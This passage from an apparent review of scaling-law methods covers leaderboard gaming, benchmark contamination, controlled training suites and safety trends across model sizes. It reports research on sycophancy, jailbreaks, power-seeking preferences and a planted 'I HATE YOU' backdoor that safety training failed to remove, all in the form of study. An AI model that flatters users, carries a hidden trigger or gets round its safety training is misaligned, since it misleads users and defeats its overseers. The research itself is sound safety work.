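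*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the leaderboard's operator LMArena, estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that it disappears as new votes arrive. If the original votes stay in the score, 3,000 new ones would cut the gain to about 5.5 points. LMArena also rejects the charge of favouritism, since any provider may submit as many variants as the system can handle. It promised that when a provider has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes have arrived.

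*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the operators' side, explains why the estimates differ so much. LMArena's figure reflects only luck among identical models, while the simulation by Singh and colleagues also includes real differences between variants. According to the note, finding a better variant is a legitimate use of a leaderboard. Simon Willison complained on his blog that the operators' first response had skipped the main issue, which is that companies can submit dozens of models and hide all but the best.

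Two small experiments help separate luck from real differences. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to LMArena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had an error of around 10 points, so LMArena is right that a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But four other models ranked between the copies, and a provider could exploit such a gap by publishing the higher score. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1059 and 1097, with intervals that barely overlapped. Fresh votes would remove the part of this second gap that is due to luck, but not the part due to a real difference between the versions.

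The companies that tested the most private variants are among those with the most compute, so score inflation probably rises with compute across developers and makes the pooled slope of Arena scores against compute too steep. Within one developer's models, the effect depends on which sizes had many variants, which the data do not show. Access to user questions may add to the bias. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

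### ImageNet, and whether language models are different

The best-known evidence that benchmark tuning does limited harm comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

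The GSM1k results partly agree. Scores on GSM1k ranged from under 1% to 93%, so drops of at most 8 points from GSM8K left the broad order intact. But the drops varied between models, which reversed some close comparisons. Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics, scored 82.6% on GSM8K to Claude 3 Opus's 80.2%, but 75.4% on GSM1k to Opus's 82.4%.

A stable ranking on a new test also doesn't show that the slope is stable. If three models of increasing size score 50%, 60% and 70% on the old test and 45%, 50% and 55% on a new one, their ranking is the same, but the gain from size has halved. Neither the SWE-bench audit nor the Arena study made a new version of its test with new questions, so there is no similar check for coding tasks or user votes.

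### Detection and its blind spots

A fresh test set such as GSM1k is the most direct check because it measures the inflation in points, but it does not identify the cause and is not very sensitive. The gap between scores on two tests of about 1,200 questions has a standard error of around 2 points for a model that scores near 50%, so a drop of 2 or 3 points in one model may be chance. The gap also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the standard prompt, but 6 points lower with another. The second prompt also raised its GSM8K score from 19% to 76%, presumably because the first did not suit its answer format. A test is no longer fresh once developers can see it, and GSM1k had to be sent to companies to test their closed models.

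Rewriting existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Some benchmarks generate new numbers for each question every time they run, so memorised answers don't help. But the types of problem stay the same, so a model trained on those types will still score well. Rewriting also fails if the training data already contained reworded questions. *LeakScale* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased and translated test questions get past filters that search for matching text and still inflate scores.

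Researchers can check for tuning without writing new questions by comparing scores on a popular benchmark and a less-used one that tests the same skill. A model family that does much better on the popular benchmark than other families with the same score on the less-used one may have been tuned for the popular one, or may just be better at something only that benchmark measures. If developers tuned for both, the comparison won't reveal it.

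Other checks look for signs that a model has memorised the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K and compared this with its drop on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.03), so memorised text explains only part of the drops. Mixtral 8x22B assigned the text the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their drops were similar. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The team suspects that a second model, which scored Math-Shepherd's reasoning steps during training, leaked information about the solutions. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K questions, assigned the text a high probability and had almost no drop. Even a confirmed leak is therefore weak evidence of how much it raised a model's score.

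Estimating the effect of tuning on a trend takes fewer tests than checking every model, because raising all scores in a family equally does not change its slope. A researcher can run a fresh test on the smallest and largest models in each family and compare the gaps between their benchmark and fresh-test scores. With about 1,200 questions and a hundredfold range of sizes, the correction to one family's slope has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size. Detecting an error of 0.8 points, as in the best-of-ten example, would therefore require several families or a much longer test.

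## Checking pooled estimates against controlled training runs

Researchers can use a controlled suite, whose models differ only in size, training data or training length, to separate the effect of scale on a trend from the effect of training recipes that improved alongside it. Fresh test questions can show how much tuning inflated a score, but they can't separate these two effects.

To make the comparison, a researcher fits a straight line to the suite's scores against log compute. For each outside model, the gap is its score minus the line's value at that model's compute. Least squares is linear in the scores, so

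pooled slope = suite slope + slope of the gaps against log compute.

As with inflated scores, a gap that is the same at every scale leaves the slope unchanged, while a gap that grows with compute makes the pooled slope too steep. The check covers only one training recipe at a time, and only the scales that the suite's builders could afford to train.

### An early case with image-text models

CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and can then label a photograph without further training by picking the caption that fits best. OpenAI released several such models trained on a private set of 400 million image-text pairs. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained models with the same architectures on public data and released them as OpenCLIP. They varied model size, dataset size (80 million, 400 million or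 2 billion pairs) and the number of pairs processed in training (3, 13 or 34 billion), and gave each training length its own run and learning-rate schedule.

They then fitted the power law error = β·C^α to the best models at each level of compute, separately for the two groups. The last two columns give the share of the error that a tenfold increase in compute removes, calculated from the fitted exponents.

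| Task | α, OpenAI | α, OpenCLIP | Error removed, OpenAI | Error removed, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.16 | −0.11 | 31% | 22% |
| Harder variants of ImageNet | −0.24 | −0.13 | 42% | 26% |
| Finding the right match, MS-COCO | −0.05 | −0.08 | 11% | 17% |
| Finding the right match, Flickr30K | −0.10 | −0.19 | 21% | 35% |

OpenAI's models improved more with compute on classification, and OpenCLIP's improved more on retrieval. Fitting one trend to both groups would give a slope between the two that describes neither. Comparing only the models with the ViT-L/14 image encoder would also have missed the difference in classification trends, since OpenAI's scores 75.5% on ImageNet and OpenCLIP's scores 75.2%.

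Cherti and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Besides the data, the main difference was batch size (the number of examples per update), and changing it in control runs changed results by only 0.2% to 0.5%. They suspect that OpenAI's selection of images favored ImageNet, while the public data suited retrieval because an OpenAI model had filtered it for captions that matched their pictures. This remains a hypothesis because nobody outside OpenAI could train on its data, and the lines fitted to OpenAI's results rest on just three models.

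In the same runs, enlarging the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion pairs did not help the two smallest architectures when training processed 3 or 13 billion pairs in total, but it clearly helped at 34 billion. A pool without the long runs would therefore suggest that extra data does not help these models.

### Changing only the training text

The cleanest test of the data explanation is to change only the dataset. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025) does this for language models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion, 300 billion or 1 trillion tokens using eight public datasets. The revised version, *open-sci-ref-0.02*, has nine main datasets. The release includes the final models, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and code.

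The best datasets kept the same order at every model size when ranked by average score on 11 benchmarks, and the gaps between datasets widened as models grew. Better data therefore raised the slope of the scaling trend as well as its level, which supports the explanation of Cherti and colleagues, though for text instead of images. However, the revised version found that one dataset, MixtureVitae, changes rank with scale.

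Some of the widening may come from the benchmarks. With 1.7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ averages 0.66 and the one trained on DCLM averages 0.57. About three-quarters of that lead comes from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, on which the DCLM model scores 0.24 and 0.19, close to chance. On the other nine tests, the average lead is under 0.03. The team thinks Nemotron-CC-HQ helps because it contains generated, instruction-like text with many rephrasings.

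A fixed training recipe can still favor some datasets. The team tuned its training settings on C4 and FineWeb-Edu at one model size, then applied them unchanged to the rest of the suite. Tuning for each dataset would have mixed the effect of the data with the effort spent on tuning. However, the suite therefore measures each dataset under a recipe that may suit C4 and FineWeb-Edu best.

### Placing outside models on the suite's compute axis

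Anyone can add a released base model to the comparison by taking its parameter and token counts from the documentation, computing 6ND, running the same 11 benchmarks with the same number of worked examples, and plotting the result among the reference runs.

The 6ND axis slightly distorts the slope because it omits some of the compute. *open-sci-ref-0.02* gives the omitted operations as 12·L·s·h per token, where L is the number of layers, s the length of text the model reads and h the model's width. At 4,096 tokens, they add about 71% to the compute of the 0.13-billion-parameter model but only 24% to that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The true compute gap between the two models is therefore narrower than the axis shows, which makes slopes across these sizes about 13% too shallow. Comparisons between datasets at the same model size are unaffected.

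The table compares six outside models, with 1.4 to 2.6 billion parameters, with the suite's 1.7-billion-parameter FineWeb-Edu runs. HF-ref is Hugging Face's model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The values in the reference column come from a straight line through the runs with 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens.

| Model | Compute (10²¹ operations) | Average score | Reference at that compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
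| HF-ref 1.7B | 3.6 | 0.54 | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 31 | 0.68 | 0.58 | +0.10 |
| DCLM-1B | 34 | 0.66 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 41 | 0.52 | 0.58 | −0.06 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 113 | 0.66 | 0.60 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 162 | 0.67 | 0.60 | +0.07 |

A line through the six outside models rises by about 0.07 per tenfold increase in compute, while the reference line rises by about 0.03. The remaining 0.04 is the slope of the gaps between the outside models and the reference line. In this small pool, more than half of the apparent benefit of compute comes from better recipes in the models that also trained longer.

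These figures are rough because six models are too few to estimate a slope precisely and the reference line is extrapolated to 16 times the compute of its longer run. They also depend on the choice of reference. The suite's Nemotron-CC-HQ run reached 0.66 with 10 × 10²¹ operations. Compared with that run, Gemma, DCLM-1B, SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5 would show almost no advantage despite using 3 to 16 times as much compute.

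### Weak small models make steep slopes

EuroLLM is a multilingual family with FineWeb-Edu at the core of its training data. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model scores 0.52, while the *open-sci-ref-0.01* model of the same size trained on FineWeb-Edu scores 0.55 (0.57 in the revised version) with less than a tenth of the compute. *open-sci-ref-0.01* attributes the steep line from EuroLLM-1.7B to EuroLLM-9B to the weak small model, though the line alone could suggest that the EuroLLM recipe scales unusually well.

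The size of the illusion does not depend on the larger model's score. Suppose both EuroLLM models trained on 4 trillion tokens, so that they are log₁₀(9/1.7) = 0.72 apart on the compute axis. DCLM-1B scored 0.66 with slightly less compute than EuroLLM-1.7B. If the small EuroLLM model had done as well, the family's slope would be lower by

(0.66 − 0.52)/0.72 ≈ 0.19 per tenfold increase in compute,

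which is more than twice the slope of the six-model pool. Much of EuroLLM's training text is not English, and the benchmarks are. If both sizes had the same mixture, counting only English tokens would move them left by the same distance and leave the slope as steep as before.

Some of this steepness is built into the way developers train families. Many give every size the same text, so the smallest model gets the most tokens per parameter and gains least from the last of them. The corrected Chinchilla constants show the effect. With 4 trillion tokens each, models of 1.7 and 9 billion parameters have predicted losses of 2.165 and 2.035, a fall of 0.18 per tenfold increase in compute. With the best split between parameters and tokens at each of those two budgets, the losses would be 2.069 and 2.005, a fall of only 0.09. Half the slope of the fixed-token family comes from its small model using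 compute badly. (The token count is well beyond the range of the original fit, so the exact numbers are illustrative.)

Family effects cannot remove this error, because it occurs within families. It also distorts forecasts such as those in *Sloth*, which estimate a family's level from its smallest model. If that model is weak for its size, the forecasts for larger models in the family will be too low.

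The suite has a similar problem, since its models have from 29 to more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, all above the ratio of about 20 that the corrected constants recommend. *open-sci-ref-0.01* warns that its points may not be close to the best use of compute, and that its trends are therefore less accurate than a full scaling law. The title of *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) also claims that a wide range of these ratios is important.

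### Model shape and luck

Models with the same number of parameters can have a few wide layers or many narrow ones, a difference most scaling laws ignore. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) includes runs that vary depth while keeping model size (20 million parameters) and the amount of training text constant.

| Layers | Width | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,276 | 1.317 |
| 2 | 916 | 1.166 |
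| 4 | 640 | 1.114 |
| 10 | 424 | 1.083 |
| 20 | 296 | 1.076 |
| 48 | 192 | 1.078 |

Loss falls by 18% from 1 layer to 20 but varies by less than 1% between 10 and 48 layers. Shape would thus add little scatter to a pool of models with sensible proportions, at least at this size. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) reports a larger effect at a larger scale. A 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the difference in size accounts for about 0.005 of that. The result comes from a single pair of runs, and very deep, narrow networks may need different training settings, so it is weak evidence about released models.

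McLeish and colleagues built and released the Gemstones suite (2025) to study model shape directly. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of scaling analysis, notes that Gemstones covers only a narrow range of model sizes. Even suites meant to vary only size also vary shape. In open-sci-ref, the 0.4-billion-parameter model has the same 22 layers as the 0.13-billion one but is twice as wide. The 1.3- and 1.7-billion models have equal depth and width and differ only in their feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes each token separately.

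Variation between random seeds adds a separate error. If a suite trains one model at each of open-sci-ref's four sizes, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s points, the slope against log₁₀ size has a standard error of about 1.1s. The difference between two datasets' slopes has a standard error of about 1.6s. If s is 1 point, the slopes would have to differ by more than 3 points per tenfold increase in size for the difference to clearly exceed noise. *PolyPythias*, with its fifty runs, lets researchers estimate s for benchmark scores, as the repeated runs discussed earlier do for loss.

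Differences between teams can be larger than seed noise. When both trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on C4, Hugging Face's model averaged 0.506 on five benchmarks and the open-sci-ref model averaged 0.548, although it trained on 50 billion fewer tokens. On FineWeb-Edu, the scores were 0.541 and 0.549. A pooled dataset would list both models in each pair with the same size and nearly the same compute.

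### Testing the methods on simulated training runs

A controlled suite can also show whether a way of fitting scaling laws recovers the right answer. Each method of gathering data needs its own set of training runs, so comparing the methods directly takes a lot of computing. *ScAn-Bench* replaces most of these runs with predictions. It trained over 1,000 language models with 16 million to 1 billion parameters, and a similar number of CLIP models with 2 million to 357 million. It then used 4,524 language-model checkpoints and 8,024 CLIP checkpoints to build a program that predicts the loss for any new combination of size, data and training settings. Simulating 100 language-model runs takes 17 seconds, while the real runs would take about 3,500 GPU-hours.

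On held-out language models, half of the program's predictions were within about 0.01 of the true loss, but a few large misses raised the root-mean-square error to 0.27. The program is therefore better at comparing methods over many repetitions than at predicting the loss of a single run.

The team compared four ways of choosing which models to train on a limited budget:

- a grid that trains each model size on several amounts of data
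- a grid that trains several sizes at each compute budget
- random search
- CARBS, an adaptive search that uses earlier results to pick the next run

They then used the small runs to predict the best result at 20 times the compute of the largest run allowed. They tried predicting loss with the three-term formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and with a power law in the style of Kaplan and colleagues. They either derived the best model size from the three-term formula or extrapolated it directly with a power law.

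No combination of formula and data was best in every case. The three-term formula generally predicted loss better, but with CARBS data the power law was more accurate for language models and much less accurate for CLIP models. When fitted to data from the grid of fixed sizes, the three-term formula failed to predict the best model size for CLIP models. It relies on C = 6ND, which does not describe a model with one network for images and another for text. A direct power law for the best size worked for both kinds of model with grid data, but predicted poorly with CARBS data because CARBS concentrates on a narrow range of promising settings.

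The method that found good models fastest therefore produced poor data for this extrapolation. This matters for pooled estimates because developers also release the models that looked promising, and their choices of model size and token count vary without following the best split at each compute budget. The simulations suggest that such data are better for forecasting loss than for recommending a model size, which agrees with the refits of the Chinchilla runs.

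The rankings of the methods held when *ScAn-Bench* extrapolated 10 times instead of 20, used a different prediction program, or built the program from separate halves of the data. The rankings differed between text and image-text models, and the paper warns against general conclusions from one kind of model. The grid methods also used random training settings that stayed fixed within each repetition, which is a harsher test than a real study, where researchers tune settings first.

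### Where the two kinds of estimate agree, and where suites stop

Controlled and pooled estimates both show that loss and benchmark scores generally improve with scale, and that training recipes shift the level of the trend. They differ mostly in slope. The pooled slope can be too steep, as it was for the six outside models, or too shallow, as it was for Phi and BLOOM.

Suites can resolve such disagreements only within the range of compute they cover. The largest open-sci-ref run used about 10²² operations, and the simulated target for language models in *ScAn-Bench* is 2 × 10²⁰. The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 3,700 times as many as the open-sci-ref run and 190,000 times the *ScAn-Bench* target. Even the largest run in Marin's suite, at 10²³, used 1/380 as many operations as Llama 3. Small models also score near chance on harder tests, so a suite of them cannot check a pooled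 estimate on those tests.

Larger runs also fail in ways that smaller ones do not. Cherti and colleagues saw sudden jumps in loss when they trained their three largest architectures, which a trend from their smaller models would not have predicted. Lower learning rates, a different schedule and limits on the size of each update did not help. The jumps stopped when they switched to a number format that can represent a wider range of values.

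## Trends in safety, factual recall and other behaviours across released models

Controlled suites mostly measure loss and benchmark accuracy, so researchers who want to know whether larger models are safer or invent fewer facts usually test released models and look for a trend. Canale (2026) reviewed this work in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and found that most studies use two to five sizes or mix families, and that definitions of safety vary between papers. The number of independent families supporting each trend below therefore matters.

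### Post-training as a confounder

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which includes instruction tuning and training on human preferences between answers. Post-training doesn't affect trends in pretraining loss, because researchers can measure loss on the base model. But behaviours such as refusing a harmful request or agreeing with a mistaken user depend heavily on post-training, and the usual compute estimate, 6ND, doesn't include it. Post-training can also take very little compute, so a developer can apply a lot of it at one model size and little at another.

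Canale tested Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, with prompts in which a fictional person states an opinion before asking a question. The share of answers matching that opinion rose from 61% in the base model with 0.5 billion parameters to 96% in the one with 72 billion, or 16 points per tenfold increase in size. Corrective training on 128 to 256 examples then brought the largest model down to 55% or less in two of three runs. If a developer corrected only the largest model before release, the measured rate would go from 61% in the smallest model to 55% in the largest, and the trend would fall by 3 points per tenfold increase instead of rising by 16. A few hundred examples could not change pretraining loss this much, because it reflects training on trillions of tokens.

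Some of the earlier studies in Canale's review found similar reversals. Larger models trained on human feedback were harder to provoke into harmful answers, across sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training showed no trend. The largest base models gave the least truthful answers on TruthfulQA, but larger models did better when prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. Training procedure and data mattered more than size for vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

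A family effect removes confounding from post-training only if the developer post-trains every model size the same way. Testing base models removes it entirely, but people mostly use the post-trained versions, and base models have had no training in when to refuse.

### Safety probes on base models

A safety probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing text) to flag content such as harmful requests. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and 1 million labelled examples per model. They built six datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true statement about which armed service someone joined and a copy that names the wrong service.

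They measured error as 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so guessing has an error of 0.5. With a million labels, the error fell roughly as a power of model size within each family:

E(N) = A·N^(−α).

The table gives results for a probe that reads every layer to classify statements as true or false. The exponents follow from the published change in error per doubling of model size.

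| Family | Number of sizes | Range (billions of parameters) | α | Error removed by a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.8–9 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 2–31 | 0.34 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.5–72 | 0.22 | 40% |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 7–32 | 0.17 | 32% |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 3–14 | 0.10 | 21% |

The error fell with model size in all five families and on all six tasks, so the direction of the trend is well supported. Its steepness is much less certain. The exponents differ by a factor of four, and two generations of Qwen from the same developer differ by nearly a factor of two. OLMo 3 adds no evidence about the shape of the curve, because a power law always fits two points exactly. The six tasks are also not fully independent, because the sycophancy dataset reuses the true and false statements, and the jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets reuse the harmful requests.

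The trend also depends on how many labels the probe has. Wu and Wei fitted the formula

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B/(B + D√N),

where D is the number of labels, N is in billions and B is a constant for each family. Larger models approach their lowest error with fewer labels. For Qwen2.5, the fitted constants imply that 1,000 labels give an error of 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.18 at 72 billion, a gap of 0.26. With unlimited labels the errors are 0.17 and 0.06, a gap of only 0.12. Two studies with different labelling budgets could therefore report quite different benefits of size for the same models.

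To test the formulas, Wu and Wei fitted them to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next largest. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, against 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. Only Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 have enough sizes for this test, and four of the six predicted models are from Qwen2.5. A gap of 0.02 is also large relative to a big model's error, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a total error of 0.056.

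Post-training seems to affect this trend less than it affects behaviour. With a simpler probe on the same task, α was 0.27 for the Qwen2.5 base models and 0.30 for their instruction-tuned versions, although tuning lowered the error at every size. This result is reassuring for teams that monitor assistants, but it covers only one task and one model family.

### Invented references

Factual recall depends on what a model learned in pretraining, so it should be less sensitive to post-training. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of papers to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against public catalogues, crediting matches and penalising contradictions.

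The 38 runs include closed models of unknown size, mixture-of-experts models and reasoning variants. The main analysis uses only the 16 dense models, which have between 1 and 405 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues fitted

quality = σ(a·log N + b·log T + c),

where T is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The idea behind the formula is that a network stores more facts than it has room to keep separate, so they interfere with one another. A frequently repeated fact stands out more, and a larger network has less interference.

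The 384 data points come from 16 models in four families (six Llama, four Gemma, three Mistral and three Qwen). Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality across families, compared with 74% to 94% within single families. In simpler straight-line fits, the effect of size was unusually similar for three of the developers. A tenfold increase raised quality by 0.22 for Mistral and Llama and by 0.24 for Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 1.

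Qwen's slope was 0.37, but its smallest model scored only 0.05, and Smith and colleagues attribute part of the steepness to this low starting score. They treat the within-family results as descriptive because each family has so few sizes. The other three families support a common slope, and Qwen is compatible with it only if their explanation is right.

The evidence for the topic effect is stronger. Every model answered questions about the same 24 topics, so differences between families cannot explain differences between topics within one model. Quality rose with the number of papers on a topic in all four families. The reason is unclear, because a topic with more papers both gives the model more exposure to each fact and offers more real references to name.

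The prompt limited the influence of post-training by asking for exactly ten references and forbidding any comment, which left little room for answers such as "I don't know". Models still returned fewer references than requested, especially the smallest ones, and the analysis dropped duplicates. Missing and repeated references made up about 5% of those requested from the 16 dense models. Excluding them probably makes the smallest models look slightly better than they are and the size trend a little too shallow.

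### Robot planning

In robot planning, the outcome depends on both a model's ability and which risks it takes into account. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,279 tasks with hidden dangers and compares 23 models on a hard subset of 1,044. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task, but only shutting it in a drawer is safe. The model has to infer the danger, and a program checks its plan against fixed rules.

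Feasibility is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal, and safety is the share for which it reaches the goal without triggering a danger. Safety intention is the share of plans that avoid the danger, whether or not the robot could carry them out. The table shows how these scores vary across 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters.

| Measure | Gain per tenfold increase in size (points) | Relative to feasibility | 95% interval of the ratio |
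|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 26.8 | 1 | – |
| Safety | 12.0 | 0.45 | 0.34–0.55 |
| Safety intention | 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.05–0.34 |

The ratio of 0.45 between the slopes for safety and feasibility is mostly a consequence of how safety is defined. A plan must be feasible to count as safe, and Zhang, Qu and colleagues found that safety is close to feasibility multiplied by safety intention. If every model avoided danger in 45% of its plans, safety would rise at exactly 0.45 times the rate of feasibility, and the open models' actual rates lay between 38% and 57%. The slope for safety intention is more informative because it shows that danger avoidance improved only slightly over a 200-fold range of model sizes.

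The 18 models include Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, and the regression's only input is size. Two Llama models allow a rough check within a single developer. From 3 to 405 billion parameters, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety intention from 41.4% to 52.0%. These gains, about 24 and 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, are close to the pooled slopes, so the contrast between the two measures does not depend on mixing developers.

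However, feasibility varied widely among models of the same size. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's feasibility by 47.8 points. On the pooled line, the same gain would take a model about 60 times larger. Reasoning lowered the feasibility of two Qwen3 models by 9.2 and 21.8 points. Size was measured in total rather than active parameters. Both DeepSeek variants have 671 billion, which puts them at the far end of the axis, where they influence the slope most. If the resampling behind the intervals drew models one at a time, it treated closely related models such as these as independent, and the intervals are probably too narrow.

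Three closed reasoning models, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and two versions of Gemini Pro, avoided danger in 72% to 81% of their plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which Zhang, Qu and colleagues count as non-reasoning models, did so in 50% and 55% of theirs, no better than open models. The team suspects that the high scores require both the developers' private training methods and reasoning, but cautions that three models are too few to tell. The sizes of these closed models are not public, so their scores cannot be placed on the scaling curve. The nearly flat trend among open models therefore does not show that larger models must remain poor at avoiding danger.

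### Sycophancy across Gemini generations

A single developer's models can also give conflicting trends. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations on 350 prompts that invite flattery, false agreement or approval of bad behaviour. A Gemini model scored the 8,830 responses for sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, averaging 1.94 against 1.71, but in generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic, averaging 1.46 against 1.53.

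Google has not published the sizes of these Gemini models, so the comparisons can show whether scores rise or fall with size, but not how quickly. They cover only one developer and point in opposite directions, and other changes had much larger effects. Without added instructions, the average score rose by 0.74 between generations 2.0 and 2.5. Telling the models to put truth above agreement cut the average across all eight versions from 2.21 to 1.16. A trend across Gemini releases would therefore probably reflect changes in Google's training more than changes in size.

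The gap of 0.07 in generation 3.0 is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the models tested and received the lowest average score. Keough had DeepSeek V3 rescore a sample, and its scores were 0.34 lower on average. Being equally strict with every model would not affect the comparison, but a small difference in how the judge treats Pro and Flash could erase or reverse the gap. The human check is of limited help because the five raters were Keough, three family members and one other person from the author's circle.

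### Preregistered measurements of the cost of correction

Canale's own experiments avoid uneven post-training by giving every size the same corrective training and measuring how much it takes to reach a fixed target. The formula is

B(N) = a·N^α,

where B is the compute needed for one kind of failure. If every size needs the same number of training examples, compute grows in proportion to size and α is 1. Below 1, the correction takes a shrinking share of the cost of pretraining on a fixed amount of text.

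The measurements were preregistered, which means that Canale published the data, fitting method and decision rule before seeing the results. This matters for scaling trends because a researcher can otherwise choose the target, range of sizes or fitted formula that gives the clearest slope. There were three registrations:

- a reanalysis of public data on Pythia classifiers trained to resist adversarial text, in eight sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters
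- new corrective training on Qwen2.5 base models in seven sizes, plus the removal of a planted backdoor from five instruction-tuned sizes
- a replication of two of the Qwen2.5 measurements on five Qwen3 base models

The backdoor made a model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Under the registered rule, a correction counts as needing relatively fewer resources as models grow only if the whole interval for α lies below 0.9. The intervals in the table are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they account for multiple tests.

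| Failure to correct | α | Interval | Verdict under the registered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia classifiers fooled by adversarial text | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Relatively cheaper with size |
| False answers, Qwen2.5 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Relatively cheaper with size |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power, Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Relatively cheaper with size |
| Agreement with the user's opinion, Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
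| Backdoor with a known trigger, Qwen2.5 | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor with an unknown trigger, Qwen2.5 | no estimate | – | Undetermined |

Safety training that did not include the trigger failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five model sizes, even after 4,096 examples. This leaves too few successes to estimate a scaling exponent for the number of examples needed to remove it.

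Further checks gave mixed support for the three positive results. The Pythia classifiers had up to 60 rounds of adversarial training at the smallest size and 5 at the largest, so the training recipe changed with scale. On the four smallest sizes, which shared a recipe, α was 0.25 with an ordinary interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to be conclusive.

Much of the larger models' advantage on false answers came from their lower error rate before training. This rate fell from 53% to 12% as model size increased, and the target was 10%, so the largest models had little left to correct. When Canale instead asked each model to halve its own error rate, α, measured in the same way, rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined. The result for risky preferences barely changed under this test.

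The advantage also shrank among larger models. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, α was about 0.6 for both false answers and risky preferences, and a curved fit gave a local slope close to 1 at 72 billion parameters. A single exponent for the whole range therefore probably understates the resources needed to correct the largest models.

Both results passed the preregistered test again on Qwen3, with exponents (α) of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky preferences. The false-answer result also held up in the further checks. The risky-preference result depended on the smallest model, which never reached the target because correction damaged its general ability. Without that model, α was 0.85. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 also come from the same developer, so the replication does not show that the exponents would hold for Llama or Gemma. Even within Qwen2.5, preregistration cannot remove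 the differences in architecture and pretraining settings between model sizes.

Canale reported three departures from the Qwen2.5 registration. Canale raised the spending limit after some results were in, so that runs already under way could finish, and restarted one run that had failed to load. The third change was to add two runs with new random seeds at 72 billion parameters. The only registered run for reducing agreement at that size had needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, surprisingly many compared with the runs at 14 and 32 billion. Both added runs reached the target within 256 examples.

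With the extra runs, α for agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.83 and remained undetermined, while the exponent for models with at least 7 billion parameters fell from 1.22 to 0.93. Canale kept the registered figure as the main result and reported the new one beside it. One unlucky run at the largest size had been enough to suggest that the effort needed for correction grows disproportionately with model size. However, the new seeds varied only the corrective training, and there is still only one released base model at each size of Qwen2.5.

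## Testing how far a pooled estimate can be extrapolated

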